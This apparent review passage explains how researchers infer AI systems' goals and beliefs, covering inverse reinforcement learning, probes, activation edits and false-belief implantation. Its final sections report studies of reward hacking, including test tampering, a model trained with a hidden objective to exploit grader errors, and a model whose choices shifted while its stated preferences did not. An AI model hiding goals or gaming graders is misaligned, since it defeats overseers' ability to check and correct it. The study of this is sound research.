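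In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. A rock can count as having the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of doing so. An observer needs some further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary, like the choice of a frame of reference.

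Their comparison also suggests a reply, since a passenger's speed differs relative to the train and the ground but is a matter of fact once someone has chosen a frame. Similarly, two observers who agree on the outcomes, the candidate goals and the trials will calculate the same MEG. *The Veto Variable* makes this point briefly, stating that the 2026 paper's preferred measures make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals.

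*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that such a score shows only that some objective fits the behaviour, not that the objective is the system's own.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although an observer can detect it only by treating the system as rational and checking whether the predictions come true. Observers can't make a predictive strategy work just by adopting it. Astrology, for example, is a strategy for predicting people, and it fails. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They wouldn't need to attribute beliefs or goals to anyone, but if they didn't, they would miss real patterns in what people do.

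This reply rebuts the claim that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. None of the four balloons fit the wall-following triangle's behaviour well as a goal, and no observer using the same hypotheses could have found otherwise. The reply is less helpful for identifying a single goal, because several patterns can be real at once. For example, the mouse on the icy floor is predictable both as seeking the cheese and as seeking the right-hand square.

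An experimenter could answer many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse by changing its situation. Swapping the cheese would show whether the mouse chases a replacement piece, and delaying the meal would show whether it still goes for cheese that it can eat only later. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same behaviour under every possible change, experiments can't distinguish them, but either would work equally well for predicting what the system will do. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the scores can be useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the scores in suitable settings.

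## Which changes to the world narrow the set of goals

A system's policy, its world model and its goal are related closely enough that an observer who knows two of them can often work out the third. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, draw the three as a triangle:

| What the observer knows | What the observer works out | Name of the task |
|---|---|---|
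| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goal | World model | World-model recovery |

All three tasks also need an assumption about the planner. For the last two, the observer must know what the system does in many situations, since one environment or one task usually isn't enough. An observer who knows only the policy can't tell which of the many pairings of belief and goal described earlier is correct. An intervention can help by supplying part of the missing information. If an experimenter decides how the world works and the system believes it, the experimenter knows the system's world model.

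### Reading beliefs from a known goal

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from a known goal and recovers the world model. Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments for a disease with two strains. Each treatment cures only one strain, and the agent wants to cure as many simulated patients as possible. If the agent prescribes treatment 1, an observer learns only that it thinks strain 1 is more common.

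To learn more, the experimenter announces that a randomly chosen fraction m of the patients will have strain 0, whatever they would have had otherwise. If the agent thinks that strain 1 normally accounts for a fraction p of cases, it expects treatment 1 to cure (1 − m)p of the patients and treatment 0 to cure the rest. It should therefore switch treatments when

(1 − m) × p = 1/2

An agent that switches at m = 0.375 must believe that p is 0.8.

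The same test can reveal the agent's beliefs about causes. Suppose the experimenter vaccinates every patient, tells the agent, and repeats the test. If the agent now switches at m = 1/6, its estimate of p has dropped to 0.6, so it believes the vaccine makes strain 1 less common. If it still switches at 0.375, it believes the vaccine has no effect on the strain. It could believe this even if vaccinated patients in its records had strain 1 less often, since that difference might come from who chose to get vaccinated.

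Richens and Everitt prove that tests like these can recover the agent's whole causal model of whatever affects its utility, including variables that it never observes. The theorem has several conditions:

- The observer knows the utility function.
- The agent knows which intervention is in force.
- The agent has low regret under every intervention in a large family, which includes random mixtures like the one above. If its regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it.
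- The agent's decision doesn't change the variables that determine how good the decision is. A prescription doesn't change which strain a patient has, but a robot's movements do change where it is. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like the robot's.

The theorem also excludes rare coincidences, such as a variable that affects how widely outcomes vary but never their average.

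Richens and colleagues later proved a companion result for agents that accept goals as instructions. In this result, the environment stays the same and the experimenter varies the goal. Suppose a robot tries a sticking door 100 times, and the experimenter lets it choose which of two results to aim for, at most 70 openings or more than 70. A competent robot chooses the more likely result. The experimenter can find out how often the door opens by changing the number 70 and seeing when the robot's choice changes.

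In the general result, P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with probability P = 0.7, the estimate is off by no more than 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of n = 101 steps and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.1). An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one gives the same precision if it can handle goals of 901 steps. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But they prove that an agent may reveal nothing about these probabilities if it can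 only pursue goals that depend on the immediate outcome of its next action.

Changing an agent's goal reveals less than changing its environment. The agent may only need to know how often two conditions occur together to pursue any goal in a fixed environment. But if someone alters one of the conditions, the agent can't cope unless it knows which one causes the other.

Both theorems recover how the environment really works, because an agent with badly mistaken beliefs couldn't meet the competence condition. They are therefore less useful for finding out what a system is wrong about. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant for that purpose, which assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own world model, accurate or not. The pizza drone with the bad map would satisfy this condition, but an experimenter couldn't check that by counting successful deliveries.

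### Reading a goal from chosen environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) recover the goal of an agent that knows how its environment works and always acts optimally. They treat rescaled or shifted versions of a reward function as the same goal, and argue that the remaining ambiguity comes from running too few experiments.

In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on square y, which lies on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. Suppose the agent then heads for y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the agent stays wherever it arrives, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.8, the agent must value y at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth as much.

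An experimenter who can decide what every action does in every state can measure the whole reward function:

1. Find the best and worst states by holding contests between pairs. In each state of a pair, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the rival state, so its choice shows which it prefers.
2. In each remaining state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst.
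3. Adjust the odds of the gamble until the agent is indifferent.

Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and the state being tested is worth 0.7. The agent turns down a 50% chance of the best state, accepts a 75% chance and turns down a 62.5% chance, so the experimenter knows the tested state's value is between 0.625 and 0.75. Each round halves the range, and after ten rounds it is less than a thousandth wide. The experimenter can test all the states at once, so even a large environment needs few experiments.

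Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. They tried many ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even with the best, the error on the worst-estimated square averaged more than 5. They instead propose choosing each new maze so that the agent's response is guaranteed to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

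### When two environments are enough

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) replaces the perfect agent with a noisily rational one. Its choices depend on each action's long-run value, and λ (1/β, using the earlier β) measures how random those choices are. The observer knows λ, the environment and the agent's exact policy.

In a single environment, the policy doesn't show whether an action is attractive because of its immediate reward or because of the state it leads to. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can assign any long-run values v(s) to the states, and exactly one reward function will then fit the policy:

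r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose there are 10 states with 4 actions each. The observer then has 40 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The 10 missing numbers are the values of the states.

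A second environment, in which the same actions have different effects, gives another expression for the same 40 rewards, with 10 new unknown values. Setting the two expressions equal gives 40 equations with 20 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. They also determine the scale of the rewards, but only because the observer knows how random the agent is (λ) and can therefore infer how much is at stake from how rarely the agent makes mistakes.

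*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses reward shaping to explain when two environments differ too little for an observer to identify the true rewards. Identification fails if shaping the true rewards with one potential in the first environment, and with another in the second, gives the same altered rewards. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this condition into a matrix calculation that an experimenter can do in advance.

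They also prove that no number of environments is enough when some part of the situation, such as the weather, changes in a way that the agent can't influence. For example, an observer could add 100 to a delivery robot's reward on every rainy day, whatever the robot does with its cover, and none of its choices would change. Experiments with covers therefore can't show whether the robot likes rain. Whether it does makes no difference to how it treats its load, but would matter if someone gave it a way to cause rain. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the more modest question of whether rewards that fit the observed behaviour will also predict behaviour in a particular new environment. They find conditions under which such rewards do, even though the true rewards remain unknown.

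Cao and colleagues' theorem is also limited to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It doesn't cover the earlier robot's bonuses for approaching a loading dock, because those depend on where each action leads. As Cao and colleagues note, such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged however the environment works. An experimenter could look for them by ending the task early instead. A robot that values only reaching the dock has no reason to set out if it can't get there in time, but one that values getting nearer does.

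### Setting the chance of rain

To distinguish the two delivery robots, an experimenter only needs to control the weather. Robot A cares three times as much about a soaked load as about a delay, and robot B cares equally about both. The experimenter puts them in a simulator and announces that a random draw will decide each day's weather, with a chance q of rain. A robot that believes this covers its load when

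q × rain stake > (1 − q) × dry stake

Robot A therefore starts covering at q = 1/4 and robot B at q = 1/2. Their different expectations about rain had made them respond identically to every forecast, but those expectations no longer matter.

The experimenter can now also work out each robot's prior odds of rain. The forecast experiments showed that these odds, multiplied by the robot's stake ratio, came to 3. Robot A's stake ratio is 3, so its prior odds must be 1, and robot B's stake ratio is 1, so its prior odds must be 3. By controlling the robots' beliefs in the simulator, the experimenter can learn their goals and then infer what they believe outside it, provided that they have the same goals in both places.

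Robot B can defeat this test by not taking the announcement at face value. Suppose it treats q as just another forecast and multiplies the announced odds by its own prior odds of 3. It then covers its load when

3 × q / (1 − q) > 1

which is true when q is above 1/4. It now switches at exactly the same point as robot A:

| Robot | Stake ratio | Belief in rain when told 30% | Starts covering at |
|---|---|---|---|
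| A, accepts the announcement | 3 | 30% | q = 1/4 |
| B, accepts the announcement | 1 | 30% | q = 1/2 |
| B, treats it as a forecast | 1 | 56% | q = 1/4 |

Robot B mistakenly treats a change in what causes the weather as a clue about the weather. Combining a forecast with prior odds is often right, but the set-chance test works only if the announcement replaces the robot's belief. Trying more values of q won't show whether it did.

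Other experiments might tell the two robots apart. The experimenter could let the random draw control a sprinkler instead of the rain. If robot B has no particular expectations about sprinklers, and both robots mind sprinkler water as much as rain, robot B will accept the stated odds and switch at 1/2, while robot A will still switch at 1/4. Alternatively, the experimenter could let the robots learn the weather from experience, as in the earlier simulator. Robot B's switching point should then drift towards 1/2, while robot A's should stay where it is.

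The theorems about rewards depend on the same condition. If an agent thinks a maze has a hidden exit or a gamble is rigged, an observer who trusts the official description will misread its choices.

### What one environment says about another

Sometimes an experimenter can't test a system in a new environment and has to predict what it will do there from its behaviour in the old one. Bellot and colleagues calculate the limits of such predictions. They assume that the AI has accurate beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the old environment, and that it maximises an outcome the observer can measure. Even with these assumptions, the observer in their medical example can't predict which of two treatments the AI will choose once a second drug gives every patient high blood pressure.

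The reason is that only 40% of the patients had high blood pressure to begin with. Among those patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond if the drug raised their blood pressure. If the AI believes that treatment 0 would cure them all and treatment 1 would cure none, it expects success rates of 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1. If it believes the opposite, it expects rates of 0.2 and 1. The success rate it expects for treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 lower to 0.8 higher than the rate it expects for treatment 0.

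The prediction improves when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Suppose a fraction h of the patients had high blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. At worst, treatment 1's advantage would be

h − 0.5h − (1 − h) = 1.5h − 1

This is positive when h is above 2/3, and an observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Observing the AI in several environments can also narrow the range.

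Weaker assumptions widen the set of goals. In this table, a treatment's advantage is the success rate the AI expects from that treatment minus the rate the AI expects from the other one. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest possible advantage is above zero.

| Assumption | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
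| The AI's beliefs match the data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It has its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of recorded successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its idea of health may be unrelated to the recorded outcome | −1 | −1 |

Safety researchers worry most about the case in the last row, where a system has learned a goal with no known connection to the one its developers measure. Its past behaviour then gives no evidence about which treatment it will choose.

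The same happens if the AI knows that something has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer then can't rule out any decision, however much data they have, because the AI could believe almost anything about the change. An experimenter trying to learn an AI's goals should therefore tell it exactly what has changed.

### What no environment can settle

The theorems about recovering rewards don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any goal fits any behaviour, because they all assume a planner. Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal, and Cao and colleagues assume that it is noisily rational to a known degree. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss Amin and Singh's work and accept that enough environments can identify an optimal agent's goal. But they point out that ambiguity about how rational an agent is may remain however many environments are used.

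It remains because, as with the mouse on the ice, a full record of what a system does in every environment is still only a policy, and their theorem already assumes the observer knows the policy. A reversed robot A would want its load to get wet, like delays and always choose the option it expects to be worst for its goals. It would therefore behave the same as robot A in every experiment above.

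Changing the environment can still show that an assumed planner is wrong. In a single environment, Cao and colleagues' method finds rewards to fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. With two environments, there may be no rewards that fit both policies, in which case the observer knows that one of the assumptions is false. Suppose the experimenter gives robot A a more delicate load, so that rain does twice as much damage. If the robot maximises expected utility, it should now start covering at q = 1/7. If it still switches at 1/4, it may be following a fixed rule about announced probabilities, or it may not know that the load is more delicate.

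A robot that passes this test could still be robot B with its prior odds of 3, or the reversed robot, since both would also move to 1/7. Passing a test is evidence for one planner over another only if the other would have failed. So experimenters have to start with a limited list of plausible planners and look for environments where those planners would behave differently.

### Checking the planner

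*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning, and finds that both fields infer goals by assuming that people maximise expected reward. The assumption can be useful even if it isn't exactly true. For example, a Google Maps project described in the survey inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. This is good evidence that the inferred rewards predict which routes people like, but weaker evidence that those rewards are people's real goals, because many reward functions would fit ordinary trips equally well.

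Economists and machine learning researchers often use the same formula for noisy choices, but economists usually suppose that people respond to information the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers build randomness into the policy itself. With software, an experimenter can check whether hidden information explains the noise by running the system repeatedly from an identical starting point. If its choices still vary, hidden information isn't the whole explanation.

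Noisy rationality also predicts that worse mistakes are rarer. Suppose λ is 1 and a robot covers its load 73% of the time when covering is better by one unit. If the experimenter doubles the difference, the robot should cover its load 88% of the time. If the figure stays at 73%, the stakes don't affect how often the robot makes mistakes, and an observer who assumes noisy rationality will misjudge its goals.

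Other researchers model specific biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann review this work. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, where an agent is especially impatient about short delays. For example, it might divide the value of a reward by 1 plus the number of steps until the reward arrives. Such an agent prefers 10 now to 15 one step later, because 15 / 2 is 7.5. If both rewards move five steps further away, it prefers the larger one, because 15 / 7 ≈ 2.1 and 10 / 6 ≈ 1.7. An agent that discounts every step at the same rate would never reverse its preference this way, so an experimenter can test for the bias by delaying both rewards equally. Without the test, an observer might conclude that the agent's goal had changed.

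A more general assumption, called resource rationality, is that a system makes the best use of limited computing power. An experimenter could test it by giving the system more time to think. Its mistakes should become rarer, while behaviour that serves its goals should persist. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it works for humans only if human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't.

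Researchers can also train an algorithm to recognise a system's planner from tasks where they know the goal. They can check the result on other tasks with known goals, but have to assume that the system plans the same way when its goal is unknown.

Most of these models treat the planner as fixed, but experiments often give a system a chance to learn. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people all assumed that a person's policy stays the same over time. The paper instead infers the rewards of an agent that is still learning. An experimenter can check whether learning matters by repeating a trial at the start and end of an experiment. If the system's choices have changed, the observer shouldn't treat its early mistakes as preferences.

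None of these checks rules out the reversed robot. In a language model, the best evidence against it comes from goals the experimenter supplies. If a model competently pursues whatever goal its instructions give it, and does the opposite when the instructions ask for the opposite, its planner for those goals isn't reversed. To draw conclusions about any other goals the model has, the experimenter must assume that the same planner serves them. Behaviour alone can't confirm this assumption, because whether it's true depends on how the model works inside.

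## What interventions on trained networks have shown

Besides observing a neural network's behaviour, researchers with access to its internals can use its activations to estimate what it believes about its situation, rewrite its reasoning, or train it to believe something false. In the experiments so far, changing what a model reads has redirected its actions much more reliably than editing its activations. It is often still unclear whether a new action came from a new belief or a new goal.

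### Comparing a model's actions with its beliefs

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested gpt-oss-20b, a small language model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 grid described in text. The model had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal square. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and moved one square. The researchers recorded 200 attempts, totaling 3,194 decisions.

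To estimate the model's beliefs, they used probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a particular fact from a network's activations. The probes gave probabilities for where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate the model's goals, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to give each state a value, so that the model's actual moves tended to lead to states with higher values. They then calculated

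belief-action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

using the probes' probabilities for both terms.

Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.7 to the agent being next to the door and 0.3 to its being one square further back. Moving right has a value of 2 next to the door and 0 further back, while moving up has a value of 1 in either place. Moving right then has an expected value of 1.4, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.4. An agent that knew where it was could average 1.7 by moving right next to the door and up further back. The total shortfall is therefore 0.7, of which 0.3 is due to missing information.

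The researchers compared the model's choices after reasoning with its choices when they forced it to answer immediately:

| Average over all decisions | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, but this doesn't seem to be because it represented the agent's location more accurately. When tested on new states, the probes placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and only 60.8% afterwards.

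The study is weaker evidence about what the model's goals are. The researchers inferred the values from the model's own actions, separately for each condition. On new data, the values predicted 29.2% of the immediate answers and 45.2% of the later ones, compared with about 25% for guessing among four moves. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the second set of values described the model's actions better. The values also can't show whether the model cares about a square for its own sake or only as a step towards another. Okcu and colleagues describe them as inferred preferences, not the model's true values.

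Three cases in which the model walked into a wall give more direct evidence that a model's actions can conflict with its beliefs. When the researchers asked about its surroundings, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked, but it had chosen that direction anyway. Someone who saw only the move might have concluded that the model had an inaccurate map or wasn't trying to avoid walls.

The model's preferred move also changed without a change in its reported beliefs. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its answers to six questions about its current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. This doesn't show that its goal kept changing. Someone planning a route may change their mind several times as they work out where each turn leads, without learning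 anything new about where they are.

### Rewriting the reasoning and editing the activations

To find out what causes the model's choices, Okcu and colleagues took 396 pairs of decisions in which the model had chosen different moves, and combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from the other. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the added reasoning, depending on how much of it they used, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the grid in the prompt.

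A single sentence could have a similar effect. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or more. Neutral sentences changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

The reasoning text clearly affects what the model does, but these experiments don't show whether the text changed a belief or a goal. A transplanted passage may describe a different position, propose a different route and state a conclusion all at once. The added sentence is easier to interpret because it contained no new information about the grid and no new goal. The model apparently tends to act on a conclusion that appears in its own reasoning. Adding text to a model's reasoning to change a belief may therefore change the model's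 action without changing the belief.

Editing activations was much less effective. The researchers worked on activations from the last 12 or so tokens (words or parts of words) of the reasoning, from which they could predict quite accurately how decided the model was. They tried three kinds of edit:

- Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of equal size.
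- Replacing a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the other decision's move.
- Replacing all the activations in that stretch of text produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases, at the layer of the network where it worked best.

A probe can therefore find information in a place where changing it has little effect on the model's choice. The model may store the same information elsewhere or use it in a form that these edits don't reach. Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the model ignores the information. But an experimenter who wants to write a belief directly into a network can't assume that the edit belongs where a probe finds the belief.

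### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues had already studied the same model in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. They rotated the grids, reflected them, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in how well the model did. A model with a simple bias, such as favouring moves to the right, should have done worse on some versions than others.

The researchers also ran what amounts to a cut test on the key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of attempts. The model therefore pursued the key mostly as a means of reaching the goal.

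The model was still somewhat drawn to keys. In the grids without a door, 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. In another grid, one of two equally short routes to the goal had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts, whereas an agent that ignored keys would do so about half the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This could mean that it slightly values keys, that it suspects the key may be useful, or that it moves towards keys out of habit. Telling the model in the prompt that keys do nothing in this grid would help test the second explanation, since a model that believed the prompt would have no reason to collect a key just in case.

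The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The decoded maps correctly identified about 70% of squares. They usually showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right place but showed walls poorly. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been among the best moves if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate map of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

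That is plausible, but the figure probably overstates how much the beliefs explain. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so even a wrong map will make many mistakes look sensible by chance. The figure was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in the most maze-like ones. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded maps, so the maps are at best an imprecise version of what the model was using.

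Arghal and colleagues also found signs of planning. From activations just after the reasoning, a decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% from activations before it. But the earlier activations were better for predicting longer sequences. Decoding them predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. As in the later study, simple edits to the activations had little effect. The researchers changed the model's choices only when they edited every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or those immediately before the answer.

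A different approach is to train a separate network to attribute beliefs and desires to an agent. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, using simulated pedestrians who chose among 24 destinations, some of which they wrongly believed were closed. Editing the desires that the network attributed to a pedestrian raised the predicted probability of the new kind of destination by about 14 to 34 percentage points. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only about 2 points. The simulator supplied the correct beliefs and desires during training, and Doering and colleagues don't claim that an observer could recover them from behaviour alone. The edits also show how the network makes its predictions, which isn't necessarily how the pedestrians choose. When the researchers gave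 the simulated pedestrians the same edited beliefs or desires, the network predicted their exact destination in only 6% to 22% of cases.

### Making a model believe something false

Nobody has a list of a language model's true beliefs to train such an observer on, but an experimenter can try to give a model a known belief and see how the model behaves. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers have one language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary training text.

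In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant false claims one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared the method with stating the claims persuasively in the prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

The researchers first checked whether the models used the claims in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted and the document-trained models usually did, except when the claims were absurd. The researchers then challenged the models by warning them that their training had included something false, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. The document-trained models mostly kept to their claims, while the prompted models often abandoned them.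 Models whose weights had been edited directly did badly on nearly every test.

This is a problem for informational interventions that rely on a prompt, because a prompted model may act on a claim across many tasks without believing it.

Even the document-trained models were not always consistent. One had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used this law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs. On this view, an experimenter should ask which tendencies changed, because testing one may reveal little about the others.

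Probes also left it unclear whether the models believed the implanted claims. Ordinary probes for truth classified most of these claims as true, including some that the models had been given in prompts and abandoned under pressure. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. These detected most of the falsehoods, but missed the most plausible ones that the models had learned from documents. A detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, because the probes could have picked up on quirks of the documents, which had more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, for example.

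Training a new model for every belief is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim in the tags. They tested it on new claims and counted an answer as a success if it relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt as a source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user challenged it, the trained model was still more likely to back down than models trained on a single claim.

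A model could pass this test by learning not to mention the tags. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also translated the model's intermediate activations into words and counted how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared often when the original model read a false claim, but in the trained model they were about as rare for false claims as for true ones. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't privately rejecting the claims. They also rewarded the model for not citing the tags, which raised its success rate on several tests. But they point out that this may have taught the model not to mention its source without making it believe the claim more deeply.

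A tester interested in goals would most like to change what a model believes about its situation, such as whether anyone is watching it. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim to have achieved this, because behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes such a statement or only acts as if it were true. In scenarios that tempt a model to act against the company it works for, the tags did not clearly work better than ordinary text in the prompt. All these results come from small models, and more capable ones may be better at detecting that a tagged claim conflicts with their existing knowledge.

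### When information changes what a model pursues

New information that changes only a model's beliefs about how to achieve its goals can reveal a goal the model already has. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried something like this with a model they had given a hidden objective. They trained it on documents about errors in reward models, the systems that developers use to grade an AI's answers, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model went on to exploit other errors that it had only read about. Three of the four teams who audited the model without knowing its objective discovered it.

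A goal of getting high grades would explain this, since the model had learned from the documents how to get them, but separate habits wouldn't, because training had never rewarded the model for exploiting the other errors. The result is therefore better evidence of a goal than any number of examples of behaviour that training rewarded. It would be weaker evidence if the model tends to imitate what it has read about models like itself.

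Training a model on descriptions of a behavior can change how often the model does it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Some documents described the AI model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and others said that Claude never did it. None contained examples to imitate. In the largest of one series of models, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first kind of document and fell to 3.5% after training on the second.

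The documents may have changed either the model's goals or its predictions about how a model like itself would behave. The second explanation resembles active inference, in which a prediction about one's own behaviour can work as a goal. The results also suggest that a model's goals and its beliefs about how to achieve them can change separately. The documents in which Claude never reward hacks made this model hack less, but they also made it reason more often about maximising reward, in 2.2% of responses instead of 0.5%. Some of these documents included the claim that following the user's intentions was the best way to get reward. The model may have come to value reward slightly more while learning that honest work was the way to get it.

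Most of these effects did not last through further training of the kind developers normally use. That training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program, and left only small effects on milder kinds of reward hacking.

Training on documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. In the first copy's documents, cream cheese was preferred to Brie because it was affordable, and in the second copy's, because it was American. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing these preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

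The cheese preferences were consistent with both goals, so an observer who knew only about the conversations could not have predicted this difference. The documents determined which goal the model learned. The documents and conversations together had a stronger effect than either had alone.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested how robust this effect is. The models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had trained on the profit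 documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. But in conversation it could still recall the charter's rules, and it said it preferred following rules to making money about as often as before. An experimenter who had only interviewed it would have missed the change in its choices.

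Baines and colleagues also come close to repeating the test of means that a model has only read about. In the final stage of training, the researchers gave models examples of five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the largest model made the right choice 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had read unrelated documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules and left only descriptions. If the models had simply learned the goal of following the charter, they should have applied all seven rules once they knew them.

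### Telling a changed belief from a changed goal

An edit that changes what a model does may have changed a belief, changed a goal or damaged the link between them. Suppose researchers train a delivery robot on documents saying that its waterproof cover leaks, and the robot stops covering its load in the rain. The robot may now believe that the cover is useless. It may have stopped caring whether the load gets wet, perhaps because the documents treated wet loads as normal. Or it may still know that the cover works and want a dry load, but no longer use that knowledge when it chooses an action.

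No single task can distinguish all three, but they predict different results across several:

| Test | Belief changed | Goal changed | Link damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what happens to a covered load in the rain | "It gets wet" | "It stays dry" | "It stays dry" |
| Offer a shed where the robot can wait out the rain | Uses it | Ignores it | Uses it |
| Show the robot that this particular cover is waterproof | Starts covering again | Still doesn't cover | Still doesn't cover |
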